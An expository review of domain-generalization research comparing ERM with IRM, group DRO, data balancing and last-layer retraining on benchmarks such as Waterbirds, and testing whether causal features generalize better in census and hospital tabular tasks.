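Qiao and Low (2024) ask when ERM should fail in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. They study linear classifiers with more parameters than training examples. These classifiers can fit every label by using the stable features and memorising the mislabelled examples, or by using a shortcut and memorising the examples where the shortcut disagrees with the given label.

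Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example makes the weights larger. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the true label in a share γ of n examples, and noise flips a share η of the labels. The shortcut classifier then has to memorise more examples than the stable one, and the difference is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

With 10,000 examples, γ = 90% and no noise, the shortcut classifier must memorise 1,000 examples and the stable classifier none. With 25% noise, they must memorise 3,000 and 2,500, so the difference falls from 1,000 to 500. Qiao and Low assume that the shortcut needs smaller weights than the stable features do, as when grass is easier to recognise than a cow. Noise can therefore lead training to favour the shortcut.

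In their synthetic experiments, IRM and some other specialised methods resisted this effect. But when Qiao and Low added label noise to real benchmark datasets, they found no clear evidence that these methods outperformed ERM. Accurate labels therefore cannot be the only reason ERM does well on photographs. Qiao and Low conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice.

### Whether the benchmarks test the question

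*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. It argues that most benchmarks lack the shifts in which relying on a spurious feature would hurt accuracy, so ERM's good results on them are little evidence of whether removing such features would help.

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if, in the test environment, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label reverses or the feature's signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

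An example shows how far is enough. Suppose a stable feature C and an unstable feature U both have mean 1 for one label and −1 for the other, with independent normal noise of variance 1. ERM then gives them equal weight. The table shows what happens when only U's mean changes in the test environment.

| Mean of U in the test environment | ERM, using C and U | C alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92% | 84% |
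| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (complete reversal) | 50% | 84% |

ERM does worse than C alone once the mean of U falls by more than half, so the correlation doesn't have to reverse. ERM also does worse if the mean stays at 1 but the variance of U's noise more than triples. A benchmark where the mean falls only to 0.7 contains a real concept shift, but ERM would still score higher on it than a perfect invariant method.

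The example also shows how this condition relates to accuracy on the line. Models that give U more weight, up to the weight that ERM gives it, are more accurate in training. When the mean of U falls to 0.7, most of them are also more accurate in the test environment, so the points slope upwards. When it falls to zero or below, they are less accurate in the test environment, so the points slope downwards. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore argue that a benchmark with a strong upward line cannot be a good test of robustness to spurious correlations.

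Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they audited, so only a few pass. The coloured digits pass because their correlation reverses. PACS and Terra Incognita do not pass in their usual form, because in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy correlate at 0.81 in one and 0.89 in the other. Among the real datasets, Camelyon17 may pass because its models do not follow a regular line. But other sources of variation could also scatter the results, so the lack of a line does not prove that a spurious feature has changed. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

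*NICO++* (2023) measured covariate shift and concept shift in several photo datasets and presented its own high covariate shift and low concept shift as an advantage. Such a dataset is useful for testing whether a model recognises objects in unfamiliar settings, but it gives an invariant method little opportunity to beat ERM.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. If its shifts resemble those a user will face, a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a good reason to use ERM, even if the model relies on features that do not cause the label. It is a weaker reason if the user may face a stronger shift or cares about particular groups within the test data.

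### Subsets where better models do worse

One model can do better than another on some groups of examples in a test set and worse on others. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 70% on three quarters of the test images, but A scores 50% and B 60% on the rest. A scores higher overall, with 80% against 67.5%, even though it is worse on a quarter of the images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups:

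1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which of the out-of-distribution examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for S examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

Testing every subset is infeasible, so the search gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

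correlation(in-distribution accuracy, weighted out-of-distribution accuracy) + λ(S − Σⱼ s_j)²

The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to S. The next table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Test data | All examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
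| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

For the X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 in the full test set and −0.60 in the subset. Harmful patterns therefore seem to be rare in PACS but common in some of the other datasets. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and pictures from infrared cameras. The excluded images look more like the training data, with the animal in the centre and in daylight.

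### Could the selection create the pattern?

OODSelect searches for examples that produce a negative correlation, so it could find one by chance among the models used in the search. Even if every model made mistakes at random, some examples would happen to favour the weaker models. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used separate groups of models to select the examples, tune the procedure and measure the final correlation. Random mistakes in one group would not recur in another, so the negative correlation in the last group is not just due to chance.

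Because the models in different groups may still resemble one another, Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with different families of networks in the selection and final groups. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions did not change.

They also compared OODSelect with other ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set. The examples that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the pattern. The images least like the training data, as measured by a separate image model, often had a positive correlation.

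These checks do not show that spurious features are the cause, because wrong labels in the test data could also make better models score worse. With two classes, a model that predicts 90% of the true labels correctly agrees with only 10% of the flipped ones, and this pattern would recur in every new group of models. The near-zero correlation on the hardest examples counts against this explanation, because label errors should be common among them. But those examples also include images that nearly every model gets wrong, which could hide the effect. Running the same search on new data from the training environments would be a useful further control, since any subset it found there could not result from a shift.

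The correlation gives the direction of the relationship but not its size. A value of −0.60 could mean that the best models score 20 points lower on the subset than weaker ones, or only two. The subsets are also deliberately extreme, so users cannot infer from their size how often such cases will occur together in practice.

A user also needs to know in advance which cases are at risk, because otherwise they cannot easily collect more of them or send them to a person for checking. The subsets that OODSelect found at different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests they have something in common. But when Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe the selected images, the descriptions were inconsistent and included "extreme close-ups" and "motion blur".

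The models in the study varied in architecture, pretraining and tuning, so the results show where improving ordinary accuracy stops helping. They do not show that an invariance penalty would do better on those examples. Salaudeen and colleagues have released the subsets, so researchers can use them to repeat DomainBed's comparison of ERM and IRM.

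## Waterbirds, where the features are learned but weighted badly

In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, the background is the misleading feature by design, whereas it is hard to tell which feature misleads models on the images that OODSelect finds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a picture of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background, have very different sizes.

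| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

As with the cows and camels, ERM should learn to ignore the background if it has enough varied data. But only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and a large network can memorise those.

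### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that uses only the background correctly labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, errors in that group lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

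Half the test images of each bird type have a land background and half have a water background, which gives the rare groups enough images for a reliable measure of accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues then weight the four groups' accuracies by each group's share of the training data, so the average estimates accuracy on new images with the same mix of groups as the training set.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

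ERM minimises the average loss, which the two large groups dominate. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over models f: max over groups g of E[loss(f(X), Y) | group g]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group during training. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence.

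This does little if the network can memorise the training set. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, so are the average and the maximum, and the two objectives barely differ. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried a much stronger penalty on large network weights and, separately, stopped training after one pass through the data. The last row of the table comes from a wider search over settings.

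| Settings | ERM: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| Wider search | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |

The strong penalty makes ERM worse because the network can no longer memorise the exceptions, so it fits the majority and gets many of the exceptions wrong. Even on the training images, ERM's accuracy in the worst group was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

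A further adjustment adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which compensates for the model being more likely to overfit a small group. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

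In the last row, group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 27.7. Suppose a share π of future images comes from ERM's worst group and the rest resemble the training data. ERM's accuracy is then 97.0 − 33.3π, and group DRO's is at least 93.5 − 2.1π. Group DRO has the higher average once π exceeds about 11%, whereas waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data.

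### How group DRO differs from invariant learning

Group DRO protects against any change in the proportions of the training groups. Invariant learning is meant for environments unlike any mixture of the training data. In Arjovsky's two-feature example, minimising the highest training risk still favoured the unstable feature.

Group DRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds because the analyst defines the groups by both label and background. Two of the four groups then contain only birds on the background that is less common for their label, and a rule that predicts the label from the background misclassifies all of them.

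The choice of groups also matters for the coloured digits. If the groups are the two training environments, minimising the worst group's error favours colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. If the groups are combinations of label and colour, a classifier that uses colour has zero accuracy in two of them, while one that uses shape has 75% accuracy in all four. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, used combinations of label and colour and measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ERM.

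Group DRO therefore needs more information than IRM. It requires someone to identify the unstable feature and label it in every training image, whereas IRM needs only a record of which environment each image came from.

### Balancing the data

An analyst who has group labels can also use them to balance the training set. In Waterbirds, about 98% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds and about 85% of those on water are waterbirds. If every group has the same number of images, both figures fall to 50% and the background no longer predicts the label.

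*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) did this by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 224 images and discards 95% of the data. ERM trained on those images reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO and 85.5% for ERM on the full dataset. The difference between balancing and group DRO is within the variation between runs, but balancing needed about a seventh of the training time across the four datasets in the study. Keeping all the images and sampling the rare groups more often gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.6%.

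Balancing worked less well on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and words like "never" are the shortcut. Neither form of balancing exceeded 70%, while group DRO reached 78.0%.

ERM's 85.5% on the full dataset is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first measured. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires group labels for the validation images, even though ERM doesn't use them in training. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO across the four datasets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

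### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether ERM has low worst-group accuracy because the network never learned to recognise the birds. They trained networks by ERM on several versions of the data, then measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

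| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks recognise the birds about equally well, even the one that never saw a bird on the "wrong" background. The last row also shows that removing the unstable feature from the training images is not enough if it still appears when the network is used. The greyscale digit model succeeded because its test images were grey too.

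Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for an image is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If a gull adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1, and the network classifies the image as "landbird" even though it detected the gull. It would classify the gull correctly on a neutral background.

If this is the problem, changing the weights on the existing features should fix it. A neural network classifier consists of many layers that turn an image into features and a last layer that takes a weighted sum of them. The experiment changed only the last layer:

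1. Train the whole network by ERM on the unbalanced training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take the validation images, keep all of the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
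5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average fell because the background helps predict the bird in data like the training set, and the new layer uses it less. On CelebA, a set of celebrity face images of which only 1% show blond men, worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gain on MultiNLI was smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

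ERM therefore fails on Waterbirds mostly because it weights the features badly, and retraining the entire network to remove the background may be unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work by Izmailov and co-workers, in which features learned by ERM were highly competitive with those learned by group DRO.

The network might already have learned about birds from ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with small networks trained from scratch. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as an easy shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder object that determined the label. When the shortcut matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the harder object almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. When the match was perfect, a new last layer still worked for harder digits and clothing, but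 much less well for photographs of cars and trucks. A network can therefore fail to learn the stable feature if the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler.

### When earlier layers transfer better

The new last layer depends on balanced images that were not used to train the network. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, asked whether features from earlier layers would reduce this dependence. They froze trained networks and compared linear classifiers fitted to the output of each layer.

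With the full validation set available for fitting, the choice of layer made almost no difference on Waterbirds, at 93.9% for the features that feed the last layer and 94.0% for those one step earlier. With 3% of that data or less, the best earlier layer beat the final features by 5.7 points. Classifiers fitted only to the original, unbalanced training images reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4% with the final features and 87.1% with the best earlier ones. On CelebA the gap was larger, at 56.0% against 82.0%.

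Memorisation is a likely explanation. Uselis and Oh measured how far new images lie from training images of the same group, relative to the distances among those training images. On two datasets of faces, new images from rare groups were unusually far from their group's training images in the final features but not in the earlier ones. If the final features separate the few memorised exceptions too neatly, a classifier fitted to those same exceptions learns little about new ones. Bad weighting would then be only part of the problem, because the final features are also partly fitted to the training images.

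The 87.1% result still relies on some balanced data. Uselis and Oh used the validation set to choose the layer, and the best layer differed between datasets.

### Whether pretraining removes the problem

All the Waterbirds networks above started from ImageNet weights and still relied on the background. ImageNet models also rely on the background when they classify ImageNet's own classes. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer for nine broad ImageNet classes. The resulting model was 92% accurate on objects against a black background but 86% accurate on objects against randomly chosen backgrounds.

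Results were similar on a harder benchmark, *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), which has about 152,000 generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as beach, jungle and snow. In the test data, each breed appears in settings where it never appears in training. No method exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and larger networks did not help consistently. With the smaller ResNet-18, average accuracy over all six versions was 63.1% for ERM, 63.5% for group DRO and 60.6% for IRM. The best method, MMD-AAE, which aligns the features from different environments, reached 71.9%. Group DRO's weak result is consistent with its definition, because no mixture of the training groups contains the test combinations of breed and setting.

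ImageNet is small by current standards. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, loses much less accuracy than ImageNet models under several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) varied the possible causes one at a time, attributed the gain mainly to more diverse training images, and found that the captions and the loss contributed little. This favours ERM-style training on broad data, since a background that appears with one class in a small dataset will appear with many classes in a large one.

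Web data have their own regularities, however. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) compared photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP models lost considerable accuracy in the uncommon surroundings, more than ImageNet models did. The comparison is biased against CLIP because it used surroundings that had already caused a CLIP model trouble. But it does show that varied pretraining can leave a model dependent on backgrounds, so users still need to test the groups that matter.

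### Recent scores and the information behind them

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, July 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. The method cuts out each bird and uses an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. The network first learns to give similar features to the same bird on different backgrounds, which is a direct way to enforce invariance, and then trains with group DRO. Without the first stage, worst-group accuracy falls to 89.6%.

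The table lists the scores from that paper and the group labels each method uses. DaC creates new training images by recombining parts of existing ones.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | 70.8% | 91.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Yes, also to fit the layer | 92.3% | 93.3% |
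| DaC | No | Yes | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| Yadav and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 92.5% | 95.4% |

The top three scores differ by less than their margins of error, and Kirichenko and colleagues' own figure for last-layer retraining, 92.9%, is slightly higher than all three. Every method above 90% uses group labels at some stage, and Yadav and colleagues' method also relies on knowing that the background is the unstable feature. Just Train Twice trains without group labels, giving extra weight to the images that a first model gets wrong. Idrissi and colleagues measured 85.6% for it, almost the same as for well-tuned ERM, and it still needed validation data with group labels to choose its settings.

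Labelling errors may also limit the scores. Jo and colleagues report that the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% and their own method 95.1%.

Their method addresses shifts within a group, which group labels do not cover. It extends group DRO by also moving each image's features a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, and a longer distance in smaller groups. To test it on CelebA, Jo and colleagues trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8% with group DRO and from 90.4% to 72.1% with their method.

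## Census and hospital records, where causal features predict worse

The columns of a census table have names, such as age, occupation and place of birth, so an analyst can look up research on whether each one causes the outcome, which isn't possible for the pixels of an image. The analyst can then keep only the causal columns and fit an ordinary model to them. If causal relationships are the stable ones, this model should lose less accuracy in a new place than a model that uses every column.

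Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They found no task in which causal features predicted better in a new environment than all the features together.

### The tasks and their environments

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark built from surveys, medical records and other tables of data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) included only tasks on which well-tuned models lose accuracy between the training and test environments. Nastl and Hardt added one task about the use of medical care and one about poverty.

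Every task is a yes-or-no question, and one recorded variable, such as region or type of insurance, divides the cases into environments. The table describes six of the tasks. The set of arguably causal features includes the causal ones.

| Outcome | Training environments | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
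| Voted for president | Northeast, North Central, West | South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Public health insurance | People without a disability | People with a disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | none |
| Unemployed | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | White people | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Private and other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

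### Sorting the features of the diabetes task

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, information from government agencies and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal set adds features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain, and features that both affect the outcome and are affected by it.

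| Group | Features in the diabetes task | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Education, sex, marital status, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes | Research links each to the risk of diabetes, and diabetes is unlikely to change them |
| Added as arguably causal | Body mass index, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, income, mental health, contact with doctors | They affect the risk, but a diagnosis can change them too |
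| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, past stroke, time since last cholesterol check, health insurance | Diabetes damages the circulation, and its costs encourage people to get insurance |
| Other | State, year of the survey | No clear direct effect |

The causal set does not include every causal parent. The strict rule excludes body mass index because insulin treatment can cause weight gain, although obesity is a major risk factor. Even the arguably causal set is incomplete, because the 25 features do not include age, another major risk factor. The theorem that causal weights minimise worst-case risk requires data on every parent, so it does not apply to this task.

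### Training and selection

For each task and each set of features, Nastl and Hardt followed the same procedure:

1. Train up to 23 methods, including boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees), neural networks, group DRO and IRM.
2. Try 50 combinations of settings for each method and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
3. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on new data from the training environments and on data from the test environment.
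4. Keep the models that no other model with the same features beats on both accuracies.

The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models. The last step uses results from the test environment, so the published accuracies are a best case for each set of features. Nastl and Hardt also included the best results from TableShift, whose models used all the features, so the full set had a few extra chances at a high accuracy. Neither choice is likely to explain a pattern that appears in all 16 tasks.

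### Accuracy and the drop between environments

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, and models with the arguably causal features beat those with only the causal ones. Both comparisons allow for error bars, so they include near-ties. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

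The size of the advantage varies between tasks. In the published plots for income, accuracy in New England ranges from roughly 60% to 80%. For diabetes, all predictors, including one that always gives the same answer, have accuracies within about one percentage point of each other. Most people do not have diabetes, and few have features that raise their predicted risk above 50%, so even a good model rarely predicts the disease. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well such a model estimates risk. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight, and reached the same conclusions.

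In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less from the training to the test environments when models used all the features than when they used only the causal ones. Causal features had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where the model was predicting the majority label.

A stable rule can still lose accuracy, as a constant predictor shows. It gives everyone the label that is more common in training, so its accuracy falls by exactly as much as that label's share of the data. The next table compares its drop in accuracy with that of the tuned boosted trees in TableShift, which used all the features.

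| Task | Drop for a constant predictor | Drop for boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Voting | 11.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Diabetes | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |

On income and voting, the trees lose much less than the constant predictor, so the features must account for much of the difference between regions. A model with only age, sex, race and place of birth has less information to predict the larger share of people with high incomes in New England. The voting figures are less certain because the dataset has only 8,280 observations and the standard error of the trees' drop is 1.6 points.

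TableShift's results fit this explanation. Across its 15 tasks and 19 methods, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the drop in accuracy and the change in how common each label was. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy also had a correlation of 0.81. By the standard that Salaudeen and colleagues applied to photographs, data in which these two accuracies rise together are a weak test of whether a method protects against spurious features.

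### Adding effects of the outcome

Five tasks have features that Nastl and Hardt consider anti-causal. In the unemployment task, for example, these are usual hours worked, weeks worked in the past year and whether the person worked last week. In all five tasks, models with only anti-causal features did no better in distribution than a constant predictor, and in two they did extremely badly out of distribution. But adding these features to the causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five.

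The way accuracy counts errors could explain this result, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. Suppose high blood pressure triples the odds of diabetes, whatever a person's other features. It then raises an average risk of 13% to 31%, and the best guess is still "no diabetes". If a person's other features already imply a risk of 30%, high blood pressure raises it to 56%, and the best guess becomes "diabetes". Blood pressure would then improve accuracy only when combined with other features.

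Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal features one at a time. In the income task, accuracy in New England fell when they removed marital status, insurance through an employer, or the person's relationship to the head of the household. These features may be proxies for social and economic conditions that the census does not record.

### IRM and causal discovery

IRM and the other invariance methods need several training environments with enough data, and eight of the tasks have them. On these eight tasks, none of the methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features, but they were usually more accurate than standard models trained on the causal features.

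Nastl and Hardt's two possible explanations are that the invariance methods found representations similar to the causal features, or that they simply predict poorly. How the methods were tuned also limits what the results show about invariance. Nastl and Hardt chose IRM penalty weights between 0.1 and 100,000 by accuracy in the training environments. As with the coloured digits, this rule can favour a penalty too weak to remove an unstable feature.

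Invariant causal prediction could be applied to six tasks. In four of them, including income, it rejected every set of features it tested, and in the voting task it found no causal predictors. For unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked last week. The second is an effect of unemployment, so the only features the method selected were at least partly wrong.

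Nastl and Hardt checked whether possible mistakes in classifying features mattered by removing single features from the causal sets and adding single features to the arguably causal ones. They also tested 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. No subset significantly outperformed the full set, except in the task of predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool.

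The feature subsets that did better on that task all left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill almost certainly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so the exception does not support causal selection. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools, so a model may have learned little about some skills that are common at the test schools. A stable causal relationship does not help where the training data barely cover it.

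### The scope of the claim

Nastl and Hardt titled the first draft of their paper *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, but changed the title to a question in the published version. They do not dispute the theory of causal invariance, but argue that ordinary tabular data rarely satisfy its assumptions and that supporters of causal methods should produce real benchmarks on which the methods succeed. They also caution against applying the findings to causal inference in general. A model that predicts unemployment well from last week's work does not show which policy would reduce unemployment.

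One reason given for doubting the assumptions is that causal effects in social science often depend on the setting. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A feature can therefore cause the outcome in both places but have a different relationship to it in each.

They also suggest why using all the features might work best. They argue that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier is the same in all of them, so an analyst should approximate it as closely as possible. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome. For example, the best guess for someone with a cough was "ill" at the clinic but "healthy" in the screening programme, where illness was rarer.

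### The objection about concept shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the supposedly causal features were not stable. Nastl and Hardt had calculated a measure of concept shift for individual features after their main experiments, and published the results. Machlanski and colleagues examined these results for the income, public insurance and voting tasks, which they chose because models using all features outperformed those using only the causal ones by the widest margins.

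Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal shifted the most. Place of birth and race shifted considerably in the income task, as did age, difficulties with vision or thinking, and personal income in the public insurance task. Many of the non-causal features shifted little or not at all, so a model with all the features could use stable information that the causal model lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some features or lacked data on some common causes. The second explanation is likely in many of these tasks, since surveys and hospital records rarely include everything that affects the outcome. The diabetes data, for instance, omit age, which affects both blood pressure and the risk of diabetes.

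### A relationship that changes sign

Machlanski and colleagues use simulated data to show when the causal predictor should win:

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, a and b are fixed weights, and the noise has variance 1. The number s is 1 in the training data and either 1 or −1 in the test data. When s is −1, the relationship between r and y reverses. One linear regression used x alone, and another used both x and r. The regression on x and r predicted better when s stayed at 1, and the regression on x alone predicted better when s changed to −1.

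The size of the difference is easy to calculate if x and the features in r are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With plenty of training data, the model with all the features predicts ax + b·r, and the causal model predicts ax. Their expected squared errors are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖²

causal feature only: 1 + s²‖b‖²

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared weights in b. The table takes ‖b‖² = 1 and adds some intermediate values of s.

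| s in the test data | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The causal model does better only if the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome loses more than half its strength. If that relationship is reversed in some future cases and the rest resemble the training data, the model with all the features has the lower average error until more than a quarter of cases are reversed.

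Both x and r help to generate y, so the formula does not make x more causal than r. The experiment shows that a stable feature predicts better than one whose relationship with y reverses, whatever the reason for the difference, but not that causal features in real tabular data are the stable ones.

Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations using causes, effects and other correlated features with hidden common causes. They found that using all the features together gave the best accuracy unless a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features.

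### How well concept shift explains the results

The figures for single features are weaker evidence than Machlanski and colleagues suggest. Causal theory predicts that the distribution of the outcome stays the same given all its parents together, not given each parent separately. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂, where both features cause y and are independent of each other. If x₂ averages 0 in one region and 2 in another, people with x₁ = 1 have an average outcome of 1 in the first region and 3 in the second. The relationship between x₁ and y has shifted even though the causal mechanism is unchanged and the analyst has measured every cause.

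Invariant causal prediction addresses the question more directly, because it tests sets of features together. For income, it rejected every set it tried. This supports the view that some cause is missing or that the mechanism differs between regions, although a poorly fitting model could also lead to rejection. The test used about 121,000 people, so it could also have rejected sets because of differences too small to matter for prediction.

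Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before calling them causal. Such a check would have changed the question from whether causal knowledge helps to whether stability helps. It would also have required labels from the test environment, which a real user would not have. A user with only the training environments can look for features that are stable across them, as IRM does, but IRM did not beat the standard models.

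Although their titles suggest less agreement, both papers conclude that the available causal features do not meet the conditions under which they should, in theory, predict best. Nastl and Hardt provide strong evidence for using all the features on these tasks in practice. Machlanski and colleagues offer a plausible reason why using all the features works better, but they examined only three of the 16 tasks and did not find a real dataset where causal features predict better.

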